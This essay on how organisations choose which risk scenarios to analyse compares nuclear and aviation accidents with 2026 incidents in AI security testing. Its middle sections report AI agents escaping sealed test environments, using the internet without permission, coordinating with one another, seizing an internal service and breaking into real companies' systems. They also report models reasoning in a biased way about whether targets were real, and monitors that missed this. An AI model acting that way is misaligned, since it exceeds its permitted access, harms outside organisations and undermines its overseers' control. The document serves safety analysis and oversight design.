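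Some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU Code made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version, published in July 2025, included harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must assess.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the EU Code and California's law. Its four risk categories are the same as the Code's, so they again include manipulation. The EU Code is almost certainly the reason, since California's definition doesn't mention manipulation.

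The new framework contains much less about manipulation than about the other three risks. For each of those, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no tiers for it. It also argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which is close to what it planned in April 2025.

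The EU's list has therefore changed what OpenAI must account for, but its effect on what the company does is less clear. The published framework is only a summary, however, and the AI Office receives the full version. Under the Code, companies must evaluate their models as part of analysing every risk they identify, and must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. This gives the AI Office good grounds to ask what OpenAI tests before a release.

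The law has had a similar effect on two other areas that OpenAI had moved to its Research Categories. OpenAI has put nuclear weapons back under a tracked heading, but that category's higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. Under loss of control, the second tier includes a model able to insert subtle flaws that survive expert review, which is close to scenario D. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory too, but outsiders can now see what sort of ability would concern the company.

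### A fixed list or the developer's judgement?

The persuasion case is a good argument for fixed lists. OpenAI could remove persuasion from its own framework by deciding that the risk didn't meet the company's own criteria, but neither OpenAI nor a competitor that wants to release a model sooner can remove manipulation from the EU's list. A common list also makes companies easier to compare, because a reader can look up the same four risks in each framework.

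But lawmakers can also leave out the wrong risks, and a company may find it harder to correct a law than its own policy. John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His argument supports requiring developers to explain their choice of risks, even when lawmakers don't yet know enough to choose for them.

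A list of required risks can draw effort away from risks it leaves out. If a team has 20 months of analysts' time and uses five on each of the four risks on the EU's list, it has none left for any other risk, however useful that analysis might be. Nuclear regulators have long required designers to show that a plant can withstand a fixed set of accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. This gives every design a common test, but engineers who concentrate on those accidents may pay too little attention to smaller faults that happen together.

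The EU Code deals with this better than the state laws, because its four risks are a minimum and companies must search for others. Its weakness is that the company doing the search also decides which risks count as systemic and how many scenarios to write. The AI Office could make that discretion harder to abuse by asking for the company's original list of possible risks and its reason for dropping any of them.

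Independent audits could help show whether companies take the listed risks seriously. When Illinois begins to require them in 2028, auditors will be able to check whether a developer carried out the assessments it promised. However, the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, so auditors may have little reason to ask about it.

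## Cases in which the wrong scenarios were set aside

A list of required scenarios can look complete for years until an accident reveals a gap. After a major accident, investigators collect earlier memos, calculations and test results, which often show how the organisation chose its scenarios and who disagreed. Such records exist for the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' computers during security tests, and the models' developers published accounts of what they had assumed.

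### Three Mile Island and the large pipe break

In the 1970s, the most demanding accident on the NRC's fixed list for licensing reactors was a complete break of the largest cooling pipe combined with the failure of one piece of safety equipment. Engineers generally assumed that a plant that could survive this could also survive smaller leaks, so the large break was in effect the representative scenario for every loss of cooling water.

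In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study found that small pipe breaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than large breaks did. It put the yearly chance of the smallest class of break at about one in 1,000, ten times that of a large break. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the study had understated its own uncertainty, but also complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small breaks and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

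About ten weeks later, on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but an instrument reading made it seem that the reactor had too much water. The operators had been trained to avoid this, so they cut the flow. About half the core melted, although very little radioactive material reached the surrounding area.

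The outcome of this much smaller leak depended on what the operators believed was happening, whereas a large break would have left them little to decide in the first minutes. The large break was therefore not the worst member of its group. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found the same mistake in the planning for hydrogen. During licensing, the plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that after a large break there would be no significant hydrogen in the reactor building for weeks. The small leak produced enough hydrogen within ten hours to cause a burn or explosion that raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch.

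A similar failure had already occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was at only 9% power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He asked for new instructions to operators, which the company had still not sent 13 months later.

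GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations of the accident in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and concluded that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. Most were "not considered important" because of how the NRC approached licensing and design. After the accident, the NRC made plant owners analyse small breaks, give operators a direct indication of whether relief valves were open, and improve training. It also used the methods in the Reactor Safety Study much more, and the industry set up programmes to learn from near misses.

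### Fukushima and the tsunami with no precedent

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ordered the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1966. According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO based the plant's tsunami defences on the Chilean earthquake of 1960, which produced a water level of 3.122 metres.

In 2002, after about two years of deliberation, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for choosing a design tsunami. Engineers started with earthquakes known from historical records, varied details such as the position and angle of the fault, and used the highest wave that resulted. TEPCO used the method to calculate a new figure of 5.4 to 5.7 metres and raised some of its pumps. The method allowed for a somewhat worse version of a past earthquake, but it gave engineers no way to include an earthquake in a place where none was on record.

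A government body for earthquake research pointed out that gap the same year. It concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the part off Fukushima, and put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any one section. The civil engineers considered this, but they had no data on past tsunamis from the part off Fukushima and therefore no model of a wave starting there.

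In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers did the calculation with a model from another section and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The ground around the four oldest reactors was ten metres above sea level. Since 2006, TEPCO and the regulator had known that a tsunami reaching ground level could cut off all power to the plant. In July 2008, a senior manager, Sakae Muto, decided to ask the civil engineers' society for more research instead of starting work on defences. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, describes how the criminal investigation and trials revealed this deferral.

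A second warning came from deposits left by the Jogan tsunami of 869. Calculations based on that tsunami gave an estimated wave height of about nine metres. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, asked a regulatory panel why it had not dealt with Jogan at all. TEPCO gave the regulator its 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011.

The tsunami came four days later, after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. It flooded the site, including most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. NAIIC, the independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. In 2013, new rules required new and existing plants to prepare for a tsunami larger than any on record and to have protection in case water got past the sea wall.

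### The 737 MAX and the pilot who reacts in time

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing at too steep an angle to the air. MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It classified such an activation in normal flight as "major", the middle of aviation's five severity classes.

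The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement within a few seconds and counter it, as they would for other faults in the tail controls. According to Indonesia's transport safety committee, the rating meant that Boeing did not have to draw a fault tree for the failure. The tree would have had a minimal cut set with only one event, a faulty sensor.

Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the test pilots experienced only the tail movement. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement, which would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing had also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each in turn. During development, it let MCAS move the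 tail about four times as far as originally planned, but did not treat a failure as more serious as a result.

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta gave false readings, which caused the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew countered it more than 20 times while dealing with several alarms, then lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of around 45 years, or one every three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and relied on a reminder to pilots about the correct procedure. Three months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people.

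Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the control column. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers allow for all the alarms a fault would set off when they estimate how pilots will respond, which means rating a whole scenario instead of one component's behaviour.

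### The AI security tests of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The tests were part of OpenAI's existing work tracking cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which made the isolation especially important.

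OpenAI also had automated systems that read models' reasoning and looked for dangerous behaviour, but it did not use them everywhere. The extra computing may have been one reason, since the company now estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a focus on internal use of its most capable models and on their reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. By that standard, a test in a sealed environment looks safe as long as the environment stays sealed. OpenAI's later technical report instead describes a focus on internal coding work rather than research. The two accounts differ on training runs, but neither gives priority to tests like the ones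 that led to the breach.

The technical report dates the first related behaviour to 8 May, over two months before the breach:

- **8 May:** an agent in a training run could not finish its task without the internet and tried to get around the restriction.
- **About 26 May:** an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
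- **5 July:** staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down. The tests resumed two days later.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the breach, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

OpenAI describes the breach as an "outlier scenario" with a rare combination of causes: impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other models. Its own figures make the combination look less rare. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The longer a model worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion. An analyst who treated the three causes as independent and multiplied their small probabilities would therefore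 have greatly underestimated the likelihood of the breach.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. For models above a certain capability, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. A later search found a fourth. In each test, the model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". The two affected organisations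 that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic had been worried about security for months. In April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as a single layer of protection, and it generally reviewed only a sample of the records after a test. It has since added monitoring that can stop a test, and it now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed and that each task has a solution.

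Anthropic's explanation of the cause also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. It now attributes the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Anthropic had described milder examples of both before, but its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents because it had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution.

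This correction affects which scenarios should be analysed, as well as how blame is assigned. Anthropic's August Risk Report excluded honest mistakes from its analysis of misalignment, so under the July explanation, much of what happened might have fallen outside that analysis.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". In an April 2026 assessment, Anthropic had already recorded a model's willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It later changed its view of the tendency's possible consequences.

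Other organisations had similar incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Several organisations made comparable mistakes within a few months, so the mistakes are hard to blame on one careless team.

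### Four ways to lose a scenario

A scenario can drop out of an analysis because nobody listed it, because analysts put it in the wrong group, because they rated it too low, or because people knew about it and did not act. Most of these cases involve more than one cause:

| | Never listed | Wrongly grouped | Wrongly rated | Known and not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | – | Small leaks, under large breaks | Small leaks and operators' mistakes | The warning after Davis-Besse |
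| Fukushima | – | – | A design wave of 5.7 metres | The 15.7-metre estimate |
| 737 MAX | A sensor fault with all its alarms | Repeated activations, under a single one | "Major" | The FAA's estimate after the first crash |
| OpenAI | Agents in separate tests working together | – | Tests, below other activities | The signs in May and June |
| Anthropic | A test with mixed signals and no permitted solution | – | Fictional targets as low-risk | Recklessness seen in earlier models |

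The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic in the "never listed" column are the least certain. Both companies say they didn't expect the behaviour, but somebody may have raised the possibility in a meeting and left no record.

Underestimating a risk often made the mistake harder to discover. Boeing's "major" rating allowed a lighter analysis, and a fuller one might have revealed the combination of alarms that Boeing had left out. OpenAI monitored its tests less because it thought other activities were riskier, which reduced its chance of finding out that it was wrong.

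Every case has an entry in the last column, so organisations may need to listen to warnings more than they need better lists. The evidence is biased towards that conclusion, though, because investigators can find a memo that somebody ignored but have no memo to find when nobody thought of the scenario. All the cases also ended in harm, so they can't show how often people were right to set a scenario aside.

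### Were the accidents foreseeable only afterwards?

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who knew how the war had ended gave that outcome a higher probability than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

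Accident investigators are open to the same bias. Suppose a company receives 200 serious warnings a year for ten years, and one comes true. An investigator who reads only that warning will think it obviously deserved attention, but the staff had 2,000 to choose from. To judge their choice fairly, the investigator has to use what people had written down beforehand, and consider how specific the warning was, how many similar warnings came to nothing, and how much it would have cost to act.

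Three Mile Island passes this test easily. Dunn's warning described the fault, the operators' mistake and the likely result, and it was based on an earlier event. The Lewis group criticised the NRC's priorities six months before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced its judgement. The most useful precaution, a set of instructions to operators, would have cost almost nothing compared with the reactor.

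The evidence on Fukushima is more mixed than NAIIC's verdict suggests. The earthquake research body rated the reliability of its own forecast for the trench C on a scale from A to D, and experts disagreed about the forecast. The 2011 earthquake was also much larger than the one forecast. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found the state not liable for damages, partly because a sea wall designed for the estimated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one. In March 2025 the court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive on criminal charges. A civil court had ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, but an appeal court overturned that decision in June 2025.

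However, the courts were deciding whether the executives had a legal duty to prevent the accident, and an analyst choosing scenarios needs much less certainty. A 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 per year. If TEPCO had given the forecast only a 10% chance of being right, and assumed that one such earthquake in ten would flood the site, the estimated chance of flooding would still have been one in 50,000 per year. That is 200 times the NRC's cut-off for accidents near American reactors. It was ample reason for a full analysis in 2008, and for cheaper precautions, such as watertight doors and a generator on higher ground, while the research continued.

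Boeing employees had noticed signs of the right problem before the first 737 MAX crash. A US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result "catastrophic". In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Engineers on a new aircraft ask thousands of such questions, so neither document proves that Boeing should have expected a crash. The case for expecting one is much stronger in the months after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA had its own estimate of the risk and one crash had already happened.

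OpenAI already had evidence that its agents could use the internet without permission, because they had done so in May. The company says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. To judge the staff who let the test continue on 27 June, one would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to excuse, because staff had found two days earlier that agents controlled an internal service. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

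Hindsight can also make new precautions look better than they are. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company expanded that monitoring after learning what had happened. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, it found that the ones that check records afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

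Fewer warnings are on record from before Anthropic's incidents. The company knew that its models could be reckless, but there is no known warning that these tests were open to the internet. Someone could still have identified this possibility without hindsight. In a HAZOP study, an analyst who applied the guide word "no" to the test environment's isolation would have had to ask what a model with hacking skills and no safeguards would do if that isolation was missing. But the same study would have produced dozens of other questions, and Anthropic would still have had to decide which ones to follow up.

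## Accounting for the scenarios that were not analysed

A scenario that a team drops for good reasons still carries some risk. The *unanalysed risk* is the risk from all such scenarios, together with those that nobody thought of. A total built only from analysed scenarios leaves it out:

total risk = analysed scenarios + rejected scenarios + scenarios nobody thought of

None of these terms can be negative, so if the team has estimated the analysed scenarios correctly, the total is at least the sum of those estimates.

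For example, the team that ranked its six invented scenarios by harm averted per month chose D, C and E, which have a combined expected harm of $6.2 billion a year. That is 92% of the expected harm on its list if the team excludes F, the extinction scenario, but 6% if it includes F. Neither percentage accounts for scenarios missing from the list.

Analysis of a scenario can also miss things. Anthropic studied biological and chemical weapons for its February 2026 Risk Report but later found a gap in its protections, which lasted eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic then changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

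### Anthropic's claim about unlisted pathways

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tries to account for the pathways it did not list. It defines the risk from misalignment as the catastrophic harm to expect from its models' misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It then divides this risk into three parts:

*R* = *R*(covered) + *R*(other) + *R*(engineered)

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises by accident and does harm through one of the eight listed pathways, such as sabotage of safety research. The second part of the risk comes from accidental misalignment that does harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI model created on purpose, for instance by tampering with training data.

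Anthropic analyses the covered part in much more detail than the others. It separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it doesn't, and divides the unknown kind into misalignment that would appear in many situations and misalignment that would appear only under special conditions. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls these divisions accounting identities, which are true by definition but help only if someone can estimate the terms.

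The report covers the remaining scenarios in two short claims. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", so the risk from other pathways is low. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 7 takes up about two of the report's 186 pages, compared with nine for the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The argument for Claim 7 is essentially that Anthropic looked hard for pathways, found these eight, and has a good case that each is unlikely or that safeguards would stop it.

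Anthropic argues that covered risk is "very low", but raises the rating to "low" because of its uncertainty. It rates the other two parts "low" from the start. If it uses these terms consistently, the pathways that nobody has described could carry more risk than the eight it studied.

Claim 7 also works as a multiplier. If the eight pathways carry a share *c* of all the risk from accidental misalignment, the total risk is *R*(covered) ÷ *c*. That is about 1.1 times the covered risk if *c* is 90%, twice if it is 50%, and ten times if it is 10%. Even a careful estimate of covered risk is therefore little use without a rough idea of *c*.

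Mowshowitz considers the list useful and necessary, but rejects the claim that it is sufficient. He argues that dealing with eight known cases counts for much only if they are a "held out test set". Machine learning researchers keep some examples out of training and use them to test the finished model, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general. Similarly, a company that designs its safeguards with eight pathways in mind should expect to do well on those eight, so its success with them is little evidence that it could handle a ninth.

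Even a test on eight unseen pathways would be weak evidence. If the safeguards stopped all eight, the calculation behind the rule of three would rule out only failure rates above about 31% among similar pathways.

The pathways are broad, so a method of sabotage that nobody has imagined might still fall under one of them. Some of Anthropic's evidence also applies beyond the listed pathways. In a 2025 pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was moderately confident that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Such a model would also struggle with a pathway outside the eight listed. Anthropic found these points reassuring for most of the main pathways, but did not think them sufficient on their own.

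The second reply depends on the company noticing what its models do. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins during security tests until events at OpenAI prompted a search. Those incidents accidentally tested the company's monitoring on unseen cases, and the monitoring failed. The harm was far from catastrophic, so the incidents do not refute Claim 7, but they weaken the best argument for it.

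A developer could run such a test deliberately by freezing its safeguards, asking outsiders to write new pathways that the people who built the safeguards don't see, and having a third group judge which pathways would have got past the safeguards. The outside review of Anthropic's misalignment analysis had a narrower purpose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

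### Estimating what a list misses

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half the marked fish are in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many hazards are missing from a list.

Suppose two teams work separately on the same AI system. One finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half, so its 30 hazards should be about half of the total:

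estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different hazards (40 + 30 − 20), so they have probably missed about ten. With numbers this small, chance alone puts the 95% range for the total at roughly 50 to 70, so the teams may have missed anywhere from 0 to 20.

In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T applied the method to software inspection, in which several people read the same document separately and list its faults. Lionel Briand and colleagues tested it in 2000 by comparing estimates with the actual number of faults. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. Briand's team recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Håkan Petersson and colleagues reviewed the research in 2004 and found that most evaluations had led to the same recommendation, but that there was still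 too little experience of using the method in practice.

The estimates tend to be too low because inspectors find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones. An invented example with 100 hazards shows how large the error can be:

| | Hazards | Chance that a team finds each one | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 70% | 35 | 24.5 |
| Strange | 50 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
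| Total | 100 | – | 40 | 25 |

The formula gives (40 × 40) ÷ 25 = 64 hazards in total. The teams have found 55 between them, so they would think they had missed nine, when they have missed 45, nearly all of them strange.

Teams that work separately can still share blind spots. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two AI safety teams that have read the same papers are likely to overlook some of the same scenarios, and so are two language models trained on much the same text.

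The estimate can also be too high if the teams use different methods. HAZOP and fault trees suit different hazards, so a team using one and a team using the other may find few of the same hazards, which raises the estimate. The estimate also depends on how strictly entries are matched. Accepting only 15 matches gives a total of 80 hazards, while accepting 25 gives 48. Matching can be hard, as it was when the ASSURANCE teams meant different things by "catastrophic rupture".

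Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second scan for break-ins that can be treated as a recapture. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the flagged records. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. The formula gives (4 × 4) ÷ 4 = 4, an estimate that none were missed. This is fairly reassuring about incidents of the same kind, but four is a very small number, and the people who designed the second scan knew what the first four incidents looked like.

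The method is therefore better at showing that a list is incomplete than that it is complete. A small overlap between teams with similar methods is a good reason to keep looking, but a large one may only mean that they think alike. The count also doesn't measure severity, so ten missing hazards could all be as minor as a lost spreadsheet, or one of them could resemble scenario C.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the scenario

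Some precautions work against accidents that nobody foresaw. At Fukushima, one air-cooled emergency generator stood on higher ground near reactor 6 and kept running after the tsunami. It supplied power to reactors 5 and 6, which were already shut down for inspection, and neither melted down. The generator would have been just as useful if the flood had come from an earthquake nobody had considered, or from a burst pipe.

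The same site also shows how general precautions fail. Air-cooled generators for reactors 2 and 4 were protected and survived too, but water had ruined the exposed electrical panels that connected them to the plant.

Engineers try to cover such gaps with several layers of protection. Shostack (2026), in *Defenses*, explains the psychologist James Reason's model, which pictures safety as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. For software, Shostack's layers run from the design and code to the surrounding products and daily operations, and the strongest technical protection usually comes early, in the design. The model does not show how often the holes line up. If one mistake makes a hole in every slice, they line up more often than chance would suggest.

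For an AI company, general safeguards include disconnected backups, tight limits on access, and monitoring of everything a model does. Monitoring is general only if it can detect behaviour that nobody has described. Anthropic monitors for deception, sabotage, attempts to weaken security or avoid observation, and anything that contributes to the eight pathways. Mowshowitz would also flag anything the monitor can't interpret. He objects that Anthropic excludes steps in which the model uses no tools from monitoring, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it looks.

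Random checks are good at finding repeated behaviour. Anthropic checks 0.2% of some of its internal traffic. At that rate, a behaviour has an 86% chance of being sampled at least once if the model does it 1,000 times, but only a 0.2% chance if the model does it once. The monitor must also recognise the sampled behaviour as odd.

Odd behaviour is common, so adding Mowshowitz's category for anything puzzling would require more readers or harsher filtering. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 suspicious records a week by hand. A second stage of filtering gets the total down to that number by reducing false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removes most of the genuine alarms. The extra readers are probably worth paying for, since no other layer in the system is designed to detect problems that Anthropic hasn't named.

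### Publishing what was rejected

SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks gives credit to developers that justify the risks they exclude. A developer could go further and publish a register of rejected scenarios, with a reason for each and a note of what would change its mind. For the team that chose D, C and E, it might look like this:

| Rejected scenario | Reason | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
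| A: an agent wipes a company's records | The harm is small | One agent damages several companies' records at once |
| B: attackers strike a power grid | Analysis would avert little of the harm | A grid operator offers to test a new defence |
| F: a speculative chain ends in extinction | Nobody has described the steps | Someone describes them, and reviewers find none that is impossible |

The Department of Energy's application for Yucca Mountain listed 374 features, events and processes, and recorded whether the assessment included each one and why. A reviewer could therefore challenge a single exclusion without repeating the whole assessment.

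Outside readers find gaps in AI developers' reasoning when they can read it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic also says that it substantially revised its threat models as a result of drafting its 2025 pilot report and discussing it with reviewers. Both examples concern scenarios that Anthropic chose to write about. Reviewers could probably find at least as many gaps in its reasoning about the scenarios it dropped, since those have had less scrutiny.

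A public register could give attackers ideas, especially about biology. Mowshowitz suspects a mistake in Anthropic's argument about engineered misalignment but prefers not to explain it in public. A developer could publish the general categories and show the details only to a regulator or an auditor.

Lawyers may also object, because a written reason for ignoring a scenario could be used against the company if the scenario later happens. TEPCO's estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami became central to a criminal trial. If companies expect to be punished for recording a rejected scenario but not for failing to think of it, they will list fewer scenarios. Regulators could reduce that incentive by treating a reasonable, dated explanation as evidence of care.

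### Reopening a scenario after a near miss

A register is of little use if nobody looks at it again. In 1978, before Three Mile Island, the Lewis group criticised the NRC's priorities and urged it to learn more from the events that plants were already reporting. The following year the NRC set up the *Accident Sequence Precursor* programme. A *precursor* is an event that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong.

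NRC analysts work through each case as follows:

1. Read the reports that plants have to submit about failures and unplanned shutdowns, and pick out those that might matter.
2. Take a risk model of the plant and mark as failed whatever really failed.
3. Leave everything else at its usual chance of failure, and calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged.
4. Call the event a precursor if that probability, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million. At one in 1,000 or more, the event is a *significant* precursor.

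The same steps work for the disk-cleaning agent. Suppose the agent deletes the backups, the employee approves without looking, and the company notices three months later. The drive didn't fail, so the company lost nothing. But with a 5% chance of failing each year, the drive had about a 1.25% chance of failing in those three months. The company's model had put the risk of losing the accounts at 0.06% for a whole year. This one near miss carried about 20 times that risk, which strongly suggests the model is wrong.

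Adding up precursors gives a rough check on a whole risk assessment. The programme's first report, in 1982, covered about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these, the analysts estimated about two to five cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. The Reactor Safety Study, which added up analysed scenarios, had estimated about one per 20,000 years. The industry disputed the new estimate, and plants had fixed some of the weaknesses by then. Even so, the size of the gap suggested that the study had left out some scenarios or underestimated the probabilities of those it included.

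The programme can also show how serious a known problem has become. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's analysts later estimated the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000. By then the NRC had already ordered stricter inspections of lids at similar plants, so the calculation confirmed a danger it had already acted on.

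AI developers could review incidents in the same way, but they cannot yet calculate the risk as nuclear analysts do. Nuclear analysts have a risk model for every plant and a single outcome whose probability they calculate. An AI developer has neither, so it would have to judge how close each incident came to serious harm, perhaps by asking which safeguards had failed and which were left. If only luck had stopped an incident, the developer would reopen every scenario in the register for which it had relied on the failed safeguards.

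Incidents at other companies should count as well. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the company began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, but a precursor programme is also meant to produce this kind of quick response to a competitor's accident. Such responses would be more reliable if developers had to report near misses to one body, as nuclear plants do, instead of waiting for one another's announcements.

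### Keeping some time for rejected scenarios

Some scenarios, such as a pandemic or successful sabotage, give no warning, so a team cannot learn about them from near misses. It can only find out whether it was right to reject these scenarios by studying some of them anyway.

The American tax authority, the IRS, has long done this with tax returns. It chooses most of its audits with a formula that scores each return by how likely an audit is to change the tax due. It also audits a random sample, including returns the formula would have passed over, which lets it find kinds of mistake it wasn't already looking for and use the results to improve the formula.

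The IRS's experience also shows how easily an organisation can lose this kind of work. Random audits take up the time of many honest taxpayers, and in 1995 the IRS cancelled a planned round after budget cuts and complaints about the burden. It kept using a formula based on 1988 returns for years afterwards.

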